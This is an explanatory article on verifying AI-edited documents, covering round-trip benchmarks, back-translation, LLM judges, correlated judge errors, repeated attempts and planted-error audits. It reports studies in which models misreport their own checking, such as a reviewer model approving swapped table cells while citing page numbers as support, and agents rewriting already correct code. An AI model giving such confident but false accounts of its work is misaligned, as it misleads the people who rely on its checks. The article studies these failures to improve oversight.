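For each field, Laban and colleagues wrote a parser that turns a document into structured data and a function that compares two sets of such data. They did this because comparing characters would penalise harmless differences, such as an extra space or "0.2 kg" in place of "200 g". For a recipe, the parser extracts the ingredients, the steps and the tips, which count for 40%, 40% and 20% of the score. Reordering the ingredients doesn't change the score, but a wrong quantity lowers it. This is the normalised comparison from the last section with weights added. General similarity measures, including a model acting as judge, agreed only moderately with these scores.

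The researchers calibrated each scoring function by removing parts of a document and checking the score. If $K$ of $N$ parts are missing, the score must be no higher than $1 - K/N$, so a document that has lost a quarter of its parts gets at most 0.75. The rule sets no lower limit, so a smaller loss can also produce a score of 0.75. When the researchers write that leading models corrupt 25% of document content, they mean that the score falls by an average of 25 points out of 100, which doesn't imply that a quarter of the entries are wrong.

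### Nineteen models and twenty edits

The benchmark has 310 sets of documents with 2,125 pairs of instructions between them. In the main experiment, each original contained roughly 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, and the model also received 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related documents that it did not need. Each run chained ten round trips, and each one started from the previous reconstruction. If $\hat{s}_{k/2}$ is the document after $k$ edits, the score at that point is

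$$\text{RS@}k = \text{sim}(s, \hat{s}_{k/2}).$$

The table shows eight of the 19 models, with scores out of 100. A large failure is a single round trip that lowers the score by 10 points or more.

| Model | Score after 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with a large failure | Share of loss from large failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38.1% | 86.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 49.7% | 86.1% |
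| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55.2% | 80.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 74.4 | 66.1 | 60.7% | 83.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.2 | 74.9 | 66.0 | 53.2% | 86.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 61.3% | 87.2% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 71.5% | 92.9% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96.4% | 95.7% |

The 19 models lost an average of about 50 points after 20 edits. Python code was the exception. 17 of the models kept it almost intact, scoring at least 98. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, scored at least 98 in only 11 of the 52 fields.

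The score after one round trip can be a poor guide to the score after ten. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after one round trip but were 16 points apart after ten. Compounding the loss from the first round trip doesn't predict the final score either. If GPT-5.4 had kept 94.3% of its score in every round trip, it would have finished at $0.943^{10} \approx 56\%$, but it actually finished at 71.5%.

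Repeated edits are probably part of the reason. Most documents have fewer than ten pairs of instructions, so a model gets some of them twice. On a smaller set of documents, GPT-5.4 ended with a score of 87.1 when it repeated one pair ten times and 66.9 when the pairs varied. Laban and colleagues suggest that a model settles into a stable pattern when it repeats an edit, and that the main scores would be lower if every edit were new. Even with repeated edits, scores kept falling in longer runs, and GPT-5.4's score fell to 58.7 after 100 edits.

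### Rare large failures

The leading systems lost an average of 25 points. IT Brew's *Microsoft says LLMs degrade documents during long workflows* misreported this as corrupting data about a quarter of the time. The losses were concentrated in a minority of round trips, and large failures accounted for 81% to 97% of the total, depending on the model.

Gemini 3.1 Pro had large failures in only 38.1% of runs, but they lowered its average score across all runs by 19.2 points. The affected runs therefore lost about 50 points each on average. The same calculation gives 48 points for GPT-5.4. Very few documents score near an average of 81, because most runs lost only a little and the others lost about half the score.

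Only 14% of GPT-5.4's first round trips had a large failure, so a check of a single edit will usually find none, which is little evidence about the next nine. The copied lists of numbers discussed earlier showed a similar pattern, with one model's omissions coming from a few very bad runs.

However, "large" describes the drop in score, not the harm. In a ledger with forty payments, one wrong account number would lower the score by at most a few points, so it would count as a small error even if the company lost the money. The finding that large failures dominate the score doesn't mean small ones are safe to ignore.

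### Deletion and alteration

To separate missing content from wrong content, Laban and colleagues counted elements such as ledger entries before and after. Let $n_{\text{ref}}$ be the number in the original, $n_{\text{gen}}$ the number in the reconstruction, and $r$ the score. They define

$$\text{coverage} = \min\!\left(\frac{n_{\text{gen}}}{n_{\text{ref}}}, 1\right), \qquad \text{deletion} = 1 - \text{coverage}, \qquad \text{alteration} = \text{coverage} - r.$$

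If 36 of 40 entries remain, coverage is 0.90. If the score is 0.80, half of the 20-point loss counts as deletion and half as alteration, which the researchers call corruption.

In the 38 fields where such a count made sense, deletion explained 70% to 73% of the loss for two of the weakest models, GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, but only 22% to 27% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The count can miss deletions, because a ledger that loses one entry and gains an invented one still has the same number of entries. Labelling individual failures by type showed a smaller gap between models. Deletion made up 28% of the failures for Claude Opus 4.6 and 43% for GPT-4o.

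Both methods suggest that length checks become less useful as models improve. In the IT Brew article, Shanti Greene, who leads data science at the software company AnswerRocket, recommends counting the words in documents that should not change. A word count would catch most substantial deletions but not a changed digit.

### Longer documents and the use of tools

Scores fell more on longer documents, and the gap widened with each edit. Laban and colleagues cut five long documents down to several sizes and tested GPT-5.4 on each. After one round trip, it scored 97.3 on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 90.1 on those of about 10,000. After ten, the scores were 91.4 and 59.9. With only five documents per size, the individual scores are noisy, but the trend over ten round trips is clear. Removing irrelevant documents from the main experiment raised GPT-5.4's final score from 71.5 to 77.8.

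The four GPT models tested with tools all finished with lower scores than they had without them. The tools let them read, write and delete files and run Python programs. GPT-5.4 fell from 71.5 to 68.3 and GPT-4.1 from 49.5 to 40.4. Using tools put two to five times as much input in the models' context, which may have made the task harder.

This result provides little evidence about the bounded edits described in the last section, because the models had no tool that replaced one passage and protected the rest. They had to either write out the whole file or write a program to change it. GPT-5.4 used programs for 45% of its edits, and GPT-4.1 for 10%. Bounded edits would also help little with many of these tasks. Splitting a ledger by category, for example, moves nearly every entry.

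### How far the results apply to ordinary work

The figures date from April 2026, and newer models may do considerably better. The version of GPT-5.4 tested is 16 months newer than the version of GPT-4o and scored nearly 57 points higher.

After the study attracted attention, its researchers published a clarification, Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. They describe DELEGATE-52 as a stress test in which nobody inspects the document between steps. They report a loss of 19% to 34% for strong models, which matches the five best models in the table, and an average of under 1% for Python. The benchmark did not measure whether a model completed a user's task or satisfied the user, and its simple tools were not representative of commercial products.

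Microsoft also argues that real products can reduce the damage with verification steps, specialised tools and human oversight. This is plausible, since the rules in the last section catch many such errors, but the clarification gives no measurements of products that use these safeguards. The failure of the tool experiment is a reason to ask for those measurements.

The benchmark is harsher than ordinary office work in one way, because few people would ask for 20 restructurings of a document without reading it. But it is milder in other ways, because the documents are short, the instructions are complete, and an error such as a misfiled train ticket has no consequences.

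### Whether the model attempts the edit

A round-trip check is reliable only if the model attempts the edit, the inverse step leaves earlier errors in place, and errors in the two steps don't cancel out. A model that returned the document unchanged both times would get a perfect score.

Laban and colleagues tested for such shortcuts by having GPT-5.4 compare the instruction, input and output of 12,409 steps and judge whether the model had attempted the edit, successfully or not. GPT-5.4 classified 93.8% of the steps as full or partial attempts. The model returned the input unchanged, returned almost nothing, or produced unrelated text in only 3.0% of the steps. Even among round trips that scored below 20, 82.3% of the steps were attempts, so most low scores came from errors rather than refusals to do the work.

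Partial attempts are more of a problem. They made up 16.7% of all steps, and 9.5% of the steps in round trips with nearly perfect scores. A model that splits off only some of the categories has less to merge back, so its score may be too high. These percentages are not rates for ordinary runs, because the researchers deliberately sampled from every range of scores. They also depend on a model's judgement, although judging whether a step was attempted is easier than judging whether it succeeded.

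### When the inverse step repairs the error

Reversing an edit reveals an error only if the error survives the reversal. Oksanen (2026), in *INVAR-Agri*, tested this with translated manuals for farm machinery. A reviewer who reads only English can check a Finnish manual by having a model translate it back into English, but the check misses any mistake the model corrects while translating.

Oksanen planted 5,332 errors in manuals in 24 languages from one manufacturer. Some changed a number or a unit. Others replaced a word with its opposite, weakened "must" to "should", or removed a "not" or a condition. A small model, EuroLLM-1.7B-Instruct, translated each passage into English, and an automatic check tested whether the planted error was still visible. For comparison, the same model compared each passage directly with the English original and reported any difference. Oksanen tried both methods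 before and after *fine-tuning*, which is further training on a particular kind of material, in this case the manufacturer's other manuals.

| Share flagged | Back-translation, before | Back-translation, after | Direct reading, before | Direct reading, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed number | 97% | 93% | 26% | 85% |
| Changed unit | 100% | 88% | 15% | 62% |
| Opposite word | 70% | 60% | 17% | 93% |
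| Weakened obligation | 94% | 30% | 20% | 96% |
| Removed "not" | 85% | 66% | 28% | 98% |
| Removed condition | 54% | 56% | 3% | 97% |
| All planted errors | 81% | 65% | 19% | 91% |
| Unmodified passages | 24% | 17% | 19% | 3% |

Fine-tuning made back-translation worse at showing errors, above all weakened obligations. An altered Estonian passage meant that used oil "should" be collected, and the fine-tuned model translated it back as "must". The share of weakened obligations that the model restored in this way rose from 3% to 62%. (The figures for removed conditions under back-translation are unreliable, because the automatic check often disagreed with Oksanen's own reading. Without them, detection fell from 87% to 67%.)

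The training data may explain this. The English manuals often have "must" where other languages use a plain imperative. In 40% of the training pairs whose English version has such an obligation, the other language's version does not. The model therefore learned to write "must" regardless of the text it was translating. Meanwhile, its score on COMET, a standard measure of translation quality, rose from 80.0 to 84.9, so a company that chose its back-translator by that score would have picked the one that hid more errors.

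Changes to numbers remained visible much more often, in 93% of cases after fine-tuning. As in copying, a model can't guess an arbitrary digit from its context, so a round trip should be more reliable for checking amounts and account numbers than familiar phrases.

The models in DELEGATE-52 had no special training on the benchmark's documents, so the results before fine-tuning are the closer comparison. Laban and colleagues also avoided famous documents, because a model that had memorised the original could rebuild it after damaging it. But some errors disappeared in back-translation even without fine-tuning, so a clean result does not prove that the edit was correct.

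Before fine-tuning, direct reading flagged 19% of the planted errors and 19% of the unmodified passages, so a flag was no evidence of an error. After fine-tuning, it found 91% of the errors but missed every change of the torque unit from Nm to N, a kind of change that was absent from its training data. A fixed rule that compared numbers and units caught every planted change of that kind. Adding the rule to the fine-tuned reader raised detection from 90% to 97%, excluding errors that removed a condition, but the rule also flagged many harmless changes of notation.

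Oksanen used one small model and trained the two methods on different data, so the experiment can't show that direct reading is better in general. It does show that a model's training can make a round-trip check fail. The trained reader also did poorly on real text, flagging 20 of 500 unmodified Finnish passages. Oksanen found a genuine difference in only one of the 20.

### When errors cancel

Laban and colleagues argue that errors in the two steps are unlikely to cancel out, because models make them more or less at random. This is true of slips. For example, if the first step changes €1,480 to €1,430, the second is unlikely to change it back by accident.

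Reversing an edit doesn't reveal a mistake that the model makes consistently in both directions. One of the edits to the Hack Club ledger converts the amounts to euros. Suppose the right rate is 0.90 euros to the dollar but the model uses 0.80 both ways. It turns $100 into €80 instead of €90, then divides by 0.80 and gets $100 again. The reconstructed amounts are all correct even though every amount in euros was wrong. Putting the rate in both instructions makes this mistake less likely.

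### How many alarms are right

As a benchmark, DELEGATE-52 does not need to separate errors in the first step from errors in the second, because merging files is as much an edit as splitting them. The difference matters to someone who wants to keep the edited document and uses the inverse only as a check, because a mistake in reversing the edit then causes a false alarm.

Suppose a model makes a mistake in 10% of edits, and the inverse step hides 30% of those mistakes and damages 5% of the correct outputs. Of 1,000 edits, 100 are wrong, and the check flags 70 of them. It also flags 45 of the 900 correct edits, so about 61% of the 115 flagged edits are actually wrong. The other 885 edits pass, including 30 wrong ones, so the error rate falls from 10% among all edits to 3.4% among those that pass.

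In general, if $e$ is the share of edits with an error, $h$ the share of errors that the inverse step hides, and $d$ the share of correct outputs that it damages, then

$$\text{share of alarms that are right} = \frac{e(1-h)}{e(1-h) + (1-e)d}.$$

The formula neglects overlaps, such as an inverse step that hides one error and introduces another. These would change the example only slightly.

If a better model improves only the first step, a smaller share of the alarms will be correct. If 1% of edits contained errors and the inverse step stayed the same, the check would raise 7 correct alarms and about 50 false ones, so only 12% of alarms would be correct. If the inverse step also improved and damaged only 1% of correct outputs, 41% would be correct.

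The assumed damage rate of 5% may be too favorable. Before fine-tuning, Oksanen's back-translation flagged 24% of unmodified passages, though some of these may have contained real differences. If one passage in ten were wrong and all of those flags were false, about 27% of the back-translation's alarms would be correct, compared with 75% of the trained reader's. If only one passage in a hundred were wrong, about 21% of the trained reader's alarms would be correct. Such a low error rate could account for some of the false alarms in the Finnish manual.

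A reader can often resolve an alarm by checking the edited version. If the merged ledger has the wrong amount for a payment and the split files have the same wrong amount, the split caused the error. If the split files are right, the alarm is false. This check can't find the 30 hidden errors, because they leave no difference to investigate.

If a program can find the payments in the split files, the keyed comparison from the last section makes the inverse step unnecessary. The round trip is more useful when no program can match the edited version to the original, as with a translation or a table rewritten as prose.

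## Checking with a second model or a second attempt

Suppose a company asks a model to rewrite its supplier contracts in plain language. A program can compare the dates and amounts, but it can't determine whether a simplified clause still means the same thing, and no instruction will turn the plain version back into the original wording. The company can have another model compare each contract with its rewrite and look for differences in meaning. It can also have a model rewrite the contract several times in separate sessions and check where the versions disagree. The model comparing the texts may miss an error, and comparing several versions won't reveal a mistake that all of them share.

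### One score for the whole document

The simplest way to use a judge is to ask for an overall score. Laban and colleagues tried this on 9,851 documents from DELEGATE-52. They asked GPT-5.4 to rate from 0 to 100 how closely each reconstruction matched the meaning of its original. They then compared these ratings with their parsers' scores using rank correlation, which is 1 if two methods put the documents in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

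The correlation between the judge's ranking and the parser's was 0.634 for all documents, but 0.474 for the roughly 4,600 harder cases, where the reconstruction was within 20% of the original's length and so had no obvious gap. Squaring these correlations shows that the judge's ranking accounted for about 40% of the variation in the parser's ranking for all documents and about 22% for the harder cases. Laban and colleagues write that general similarity measures capture at most 25% of the variance, but this holds only for the harder cases.

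Simple comparisons of characters or words reached a correlation of about 0.40 on the harder cases at almost no cost, while the judge cost about $4 per 1,000 ratings. Text comparison marked documents down for harmless rewording, whereas the judge gave high ratings to documents that looked like the original but contained serious errors. The judge's bias is more dangerous here because it produces false accepts.

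The parser's score is also imperfect. It gives fixed weights to the parts of a document, so a judge could reasonably disagree about how much one wrong quantity matters. But part of the problem is that the judge was asked how closely the rewrite matches the original, while the company needed to know whether any clause had changed. If one clause in a sixty-clause contract is wrong, the rewrite still matches the original almost completely, and 98 out of 100 is a fair rating.

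### One claim at a time

A judge can answer that question more easily if a model first splits the text into single claims. For example, the clause "The supplier may raise prices once a year, by no more than 3%, with 60 days' written notice" contains at least four claims: the supplier may raise prices once a year, the limit is 3%, the notice period is 60 days, and the notice must be in writing.

If the rewrite leaves out the 3% limit, everything that remains is true and reads well, so a judge reading the whole text has to think of the limit unprompted. If the judge works through the list instead, it is asked "Does the rewrite limit price rises to 3%?" and only has to look for the answer.

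To find omissions, a check must list the claims in the contract and look for each one in the rewrite. A check that lists the rewrite's claims instead could find support for all of them in the contract and still miss what was left out. It would find additions, such as an invented cancellation fee, so a full check needs both lists.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) gives an example from medical notes that a model wrote from recorded consultations. An important examination finding appeared twice in the transcript and twice in the note. The researchers made two altered copies of the note, removing the finding in different ways. A judge that assessed the whole note passed all three versions. Checking each fact separately identified the missing finding in the copy that had lost it completely, and a physician who didn't know which version was which agreed it was missing.

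Models had trouble with omissions even in a much easier test. *AbsenceBench* (2025) gave them an original and an edited document together and asked what the edit had removed. According to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, models scored between 86.2% and 99.5% at finding insertions, depending on the kind of document, but their scores fell by an average of 56.9% for omissions. The score combines the share of real changes found with the share of reported changes that are real. The proposed explanation is that attention works by matching tokens, and a gap contains no token to match. Marking each place where text was missing helped. A real checker can't place these markers without first finding the omissions, but a list of claims from the source serves a similar purpose.

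These results come from models available in mid-2025, and newer ones may do better. However, *AbsenceBench* used only simple deletions, and it warns that a model could learn to spot these and still overlook a missing argument or piece of evidence.

Splitting a text into claims also creates new ways to fail. If the first model leaves a claim off the list, the judge never checks it. A claim can also get separated from the rule it belongs to. Suppose a contract allows late delivery in a strike and late payment in a bank failure. A rewrite that swaps the two exceptions still contains both, so the judge can miss the error unless each claim includes its rule. Checking more claims also raises the chance of a false alarm. If the judge wrongly rejects 1% of claims and its mistakes are independent, it will raise at least one false alarm on $1 - 0.99^{40} \approx 33\%$ of faultless texts with forty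 claims.

### One changed number or name

*Evaluation-as-Search* (2026) measured how well a judge notices small errors in answers about meetings. The researchers took 239 answers that the judge had rated as good, had a model insert one factual error into each, and had the judge score them again with access to the transcript. They counted an error as detected if the score for accuracy or completeness fell below the threshold for a good answer.

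| Planted error | Answers | Detected | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong time or order | 12 | 12 | 100% |
| Statement credited to the wrong speaker | 95 | 93 | 97.9% |
| Reversed claim | 58 | 55 | 94.8% |
| Invented detail | 18 | 15 | 83.3% |
| Changed number | 56 | 44 | 78.6% |
| All | 239 | 219 | 91.6% |

Changed numbers made up less than a quarter of the errors but 12 of the 20 that the judge missed. An answer with one wrong digit is still coherent, whereas one that names the wrong speaker may contradict the rest of the discussion. Fixed rules are good at catching changed numbers, so a program that compares numbers would catch the kind of error the judge missed most often.

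Surrounding text can make wrong numbers easier to find. *C2-Faith* (2026) tested judges on chains of reasoning in which one step had been altered. The judge o4-mini detected 93% to 95% of changes to a single quantity or sign and did worst on moderately reworded steps. A wrong quantity in a calculation probably conflicts with the steps around it, but one in a meeting summary may conflict only with the transcript. Both o4-mini and GPT-4.1 caught more errors near the end of the chain than near the beginning.

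Detection rates mean little without false-alarm rates, because a judge that rejected everything would detect every error. The meeting experiment can't give a false-alarm rate because the researchers started only from answers the judge had accepted. *A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (2026) reports false-alarm rates for judges that looked for faults in database queries. DeepSeek-R1 70B rejected 47% of the correct queries, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 33%, o1-preview 7% and o3-mini none. But the test had only 15 correct queries, so these percentages represent seven, five, one and zero false alarms. None of the differences was statistically significant, and a judge with no false alarms in 15 tries could still have a true rate of nearly 20%.

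Oksanen's test on machinery manuals measured both rates on the same kind of text. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) describes a way to measure both on the same answer. The researchers keep the answer fixed and change a value in the source passages, for example from 48% to 35%. An answer of "48%" is then right for the original passages and wrong for the changed ones. A judge that relies on how confident or well written an answer sounds, as Advani's judges of false success apparently did, will give the same verdict both times and be wrong once.

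### Repair with and without a complaint

Instead of asking for a verdict, a company can ask a model to improve the output and hope that it fixes any errors on the way. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested how well this works. They started with answers that OpenAI's o3 had given to 500 difficult questions, mostly about programming and mathematics, and had a model insert four kinds of error:

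- *Reversed causality.* High inflation forced the central bank to raise interest rates, but the altered answer claims that the higher rates forced inflation up.
- *Omission.* A database command to delete inactive users loses the condition "inactive" and now deletes everyone.
- *Swapped entity.* The answer recommends the wrong programming library.
- *Reversed logic.* The answer says to continue an installation only if the user is not an administrator, when it should say the opposite.

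Two models, Gemini 3 Flash and the smaller Qwen3-8B, then revised each altered answer, once without help and once with a simulated user complaint that explained what to fix. The table shows how often they removed the planted error.

| Planted error | Larger model, no complaint | Larger model, complaint | Smaller model, no complaint | Smaller model, complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed causality | 86.6% | 97.2% | 52.6% | 78.9% |
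| Omission | 85.0% | 94.9% | 47.5% | 79.1% |
| Swapped entity | 85.1% | 94.8% | 47.4% | 83.1% |
| Reversed logic | 88.5% | 95.5% | 49.4% | 82.1% |
| Average | 86.3% | 95.6% | 49.2% | 80.8% |

The paper's body text gives lower averages for the smaller model, 42.7% and 77.9%, but the gain is similar. Even a complaint that an answer was wrong, with no further detail, raised the repair rate by about 3 percentage points for the larger model and 10 for the smaller one.

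Omissions were no harder to repair than the other errors, which seems to contradict the results on missing facts. This is probably because the models could infer from the question what a correct answer needed, even though they never saw the original answer. A model can infer from general knowledge that a command to remove inactive users needs a condition, but not that a payment should have gone to account 40718826. The models were also instructed to look for gaps and inaccuracies, and the experiment did not measure how often they would damage correct answers.

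Don-Yehiya and colleagues also tested whether a judge could recognise the better of two answers. When Gemini 3.1 Pro compared an original answer with its altered copy, it chose the original in 96.6% to 99.4% of cases, depending on the kind of error. The two texts were almost identical apart from the error. The judge did much worse on 205 pairs of revisions by the larger model in which only the revision made with the complaint had removed the error. It chose the correct revision in 54.6% of these pairs, chose the one that was still wrong in 39.0%, and called the rest a tie. Revisions made without the complaint contained more changes of style, and the judge seems to have favoured those changes.

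The 205 pairs are the hardest tenth of the material, so 54.6% is not a typical success rate. The same judge model had also decided which revisions were correct, when shown the complaint. Its decisions agreed well with human readers', but any wrong ones would be concentrated in such a small and unusual group. The gap between 54.6% and the nearly perfect result is still large enough to matter to anyone who checks rewritten contracts, because a plain-language version differs from its source in almost every sentence, and an error is easy to miss among so many harmless changes.

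The results also suggest that a model is a worse judge of problems it can't solve on its own. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash judge pairs of revisions by the smaller model. It chose the correct revision in 87.7% of pairs when it had been able to repair the error without help, and in 72.2% when it had needed the complaint. A model that checks its own work is therefore likely to miss the kinds of errors it tends to make.

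### Two checkers that each miss 20%

How much a second judge helps depends on how often it misses the same errors as the first. If each judge misses 20% of errors and their misses are independent, both miss $0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.04$, or 4%, of errors. If they miss exactly the same errors, 20% still pass and the second judge doesn't help.

Most real cases lie in between. Let $m$ be the share of errors that each judge misses and $\varphi$ the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they coincide. Then

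$$\text{share missed by both} = m^2 + \varphi\, m(1-m).$$

With $m = 0.2$ and $\varphi = 0.39$, both judges miss $0.04 + 0.39 \times 0.16 \approx 10\%$ of errors. The second judge halves the number of missed errors, while an independent one would cut it to a fifth.

These figures assume that a person checks every text that either judge flags, including both judges' false alarms. If each judge flags 5% of correct texts and these mistakes are independent, together they flag almost 10% of them. The company could instead act only when both judges flag a text, but independent judges would then miss 36% of errors.

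The correlation of 0.39 comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, though for a different task. He had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the reference answer was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli recorded which models were wrong on which pairs, calculated the average correlation $\bar\varphi$ between their errors, and converted it into a number of independent votes:

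$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\varphi} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2.$$

By this measure, nine judges provide about as much information as two independent ones. Adding more judges of the same kind would hardly help, since the formula approaches $1/0.391 \approx 2.6$ as $k$ grows.

A majority vote of the nine models was right on 72.0% of the pairs, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. On two other collections of sentences, the best single model beat the vote by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. However, picking the best model requires the reference answers, which a company checking new documents won't have. Even when all nine models agreed, as they did on 319 of the pairs, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Kohli calculates that independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02% of the pairs they agreed on.

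Choosing judges from different companies made little difference. The average correlation was 0.44 for models from the same developer and 0.39 for models from different ones. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, the average correlation rose to 0.46.

Some of the errors the nine models shared may be defensible minority views, because people often disagree about such sentences. But even on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of the people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.7 votes. Kohli tested classification and preference tasks, so it is unknown whether judges that look for a changed clause overlap as much in what they miss.

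*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found less overlap in another panel. Its ten judges had an average correlation of 0.21, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. At that correlation, two judges that each miss 20% of errors would both miss about 7%. However, the errors missed by the most accurate frontier models were more likely to be the same ones, even when the models came from different providers.

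### Five attempts with the same mistake

Comparing separate attempts can reveal errors that comparing verdicts would miss, because two wrong attempts can differ from each other. A verdict on a text is either "right" or "wrong", so two mistaken judges always agree, but a copied digit can be wrong in nine ways. If each of two attempts gets a digit wrong 10% of the time, independently and with every wrong digit equally likely, they make the same mistake with probability $0.1 \times 0.1 / 9 \approx 0.1\%$, so agreement is strong evidence that the digit is right. But if the model misreads a smudged digit in a scan as an 8 every time, the attempts will agree on the wrong digit.

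A model can misread a task just as consistently. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) ran each of four models five times on each of 50 bugs from real Python projects, then ran the projects' tests on every patch. He calls a task a *silent semantic failure* if a model submitted a patch in all five runs and none passed.

| Model | Runs with a submitted patch | Runs that passed the tests | Silent semantic failures, out of 50 tasks |
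|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 65% | 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 19 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 33 |

If GPT-5's failures had been spread at random over the runs, it would have failed all five attempts on about three tasks ($0.56^5 \approx 5.5\%$ of them). It failed all five on 19. For nearly every task, a model solved the bug either in all five runs or in none.

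Mehta describes a model's wrong patches for the same task as nearly identical, but his measurements show only that they resemble each other. On a scale from 0 to 1, their text overlap averaged 0.18 to 0.39, compared with 0.01 for patches from different tasks. A measure of similarity in meaning gave 0.80 to 0.91, compared with 0.48 to 0.57. Patches from different tasks are a weak baseline because they change different files, and even two unrelated mistakes in fixing the same bug would have more in common. A program that looked for matching text would often report a difference between two wrong patches for the same task.

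In one of his cases, a Python library for astronomy silently converted a certain kind of data to another type when a user added it to a table. The right fix was to remove four lines of code. Claude treated the bug report as a request to keep the conversion and warn users about it, and submitted a patch along these lines in all five runs. GPT-5, a model from a different company, made the same mistake in all five of its runs.

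The models also often failed on the same tasks. Mehta's figures imply that 17 of GPT-5's 19 silent semantic failures were on tasks where Llama 4 failed in the same way. Llama 4 failed on so many tasks that about 13 of the 19 would coincide by chance, so the overlap exceeds chance, but modestly. On seven tasks, at least three of the four models failed in this way, and eight tasks were not solved by any model in any run. On 16 tasks, only one model failed in this way, so a second model could have helped. Some of the shared failures may be false rejects, because a faulty test would fail every model's correct patch every time, and Mehta acknowledges that the tests are imperfect.

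Mehta had Claude and GPT-5 state their understanding of the bug before they edited any code. This did little to help, because an agent that has misread the bug report will state its misreading. Claude's success rate went from 65.2% to 64.8% and GPT-5's from 44.4% to 46.0%.

A second attempt can also do harm when the first was right. For ten of the tasks, Mehta applied the correct patch before giving the agents the original bug report. All four models changed the already correct code in most runs. GPT-5 did so least often, in 60% of runs. Someone who asks a second model to fix a finished document should expect changes whether or not it contains an error.

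### Asking the tool twice

Repeating a request can also test the information an agent receives. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blindly Trust It*, gave agents questions that required several searches and replaced a share of the search results with irrelevant paragraphs. Their check ran every search twice and gave the agent the result only if the two results shared at least half their words. Otherwise, it returned a message that the search had found nothing. The last two columns show how the check changed the agents' scores, which measure the overlap between their answers and the correct ones on a scale from 0 to 100.

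| Share of results replaced | Searches accepted | Share expected if both results must be genuine | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50.5% | 49% | +0.5 | −1.7 |
| 50% | 23.2% | 25% | +3.6 | −3.3 |
| 70% | 8.3% | 9% | +5.9 | −4.8 |

The researchers counted false accepts in the runs with Qwen and found none. Two irrelevant paragraphs drawn separately rarely share half their words, so two wrong results almost never matched. But the check also discarded many good results. With 30% of results replaced, one result is genuine and the other irrelevant in $2 \times 0.7 \times 0.3 = 42\%$ of searches, and in those cases the agent received neither.

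Whether this trade was worthwhile depended on how well the model could answer without searching. When Zhang and colleagues withheld all search results, Qwen scored 22.3 from memory and Llama only 2.9. With only irrelevant results, they scored 4.7 and 0.1. Removing a misleading result therefore gave Qwen a chance to answer from memory, while Llama gained almost nothing and lost genuine results it needed. With 70% of results replaced, the check raised Qwen's success rate by 50 percentage points on the 60 questions it could answer without searching. On the other 240, the rate fell by 5.4 points, though that drop could be due to chance.

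The check had no false accepts, but that depends on how the researchers damaged the results, because a service with a permanent fault would give the same wrong reply twice and pass.

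## Estimating how many errors still pass

Suppose a company's checks find 12 real errors in a month's 10,000 documents. The documents could have contained 15 errors, of which the checks caught 80%, or 600 errors, of which the checks caught 2%. The company can't tell from the count alone whether the documents had few errors or the checks missed most of them.

A checker that misses errors can also produce a report that looks like a careful check of a correct table. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* (2025), a model reviewed a table of facts that people had extracted from publications. The researchers had deliberately inserted errors and swapped some columns and rows. The model approved all 40 cells affected by the swaps and cited page numbers in support. It also approved nine of ten wrong publication dates.

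The company can estimate how many errors a checker misses by planting errors, auditing a random sample of accepted documents, or comparing the findings of two checkers.

### Planting known errors

A *planted error* is an error that someone inserts to measure how often a checker finds errors. Software testers have used the method since the 1970s. The company alters some correct documents, keeps a list of the changes, and sends the altered documents through the usual checks. It must remove these documents before anyone acts on them.

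If the checker finds a share $r$ of the planted errors and also finds $f$ real ones, the estimated number of real errors is $f/r$. The calculation should treat each type of error separately, as in this invented example:

| Type | Planted | Found | Share found | Real errors found | Estimated total | Still passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 50 | 20 | 40% | 12 | 30 | 18 |
| Alteration | 50 | 45 | 90% | 9 | 10 | 1 |

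By this estimate, 19 errors still pass. If the company used the overall rate of 65%, it would estimate 21/0.65 ≈ 32 errors in total and conclude that only 11 still pass. The estimate of 19 is rough, because a checker that finds 20 of 50 planted omissions could plausibly have a true detection rate anywhere from 28% to 54%. If it finds 12 real omissions, there could be anywhere from 22 to 43 in total.

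Real detection rates vary by error type about as much as those in the table. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) used 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors of different types. A fresh session of Claude Opus 4.6 found 48% of the factual errors but only 19% of the missing functions. GPT-5.4 found 58% and 21%. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) similarly found that both human readers and models had more trouble detecting omitted steps in an argument than contradictions or inventions.

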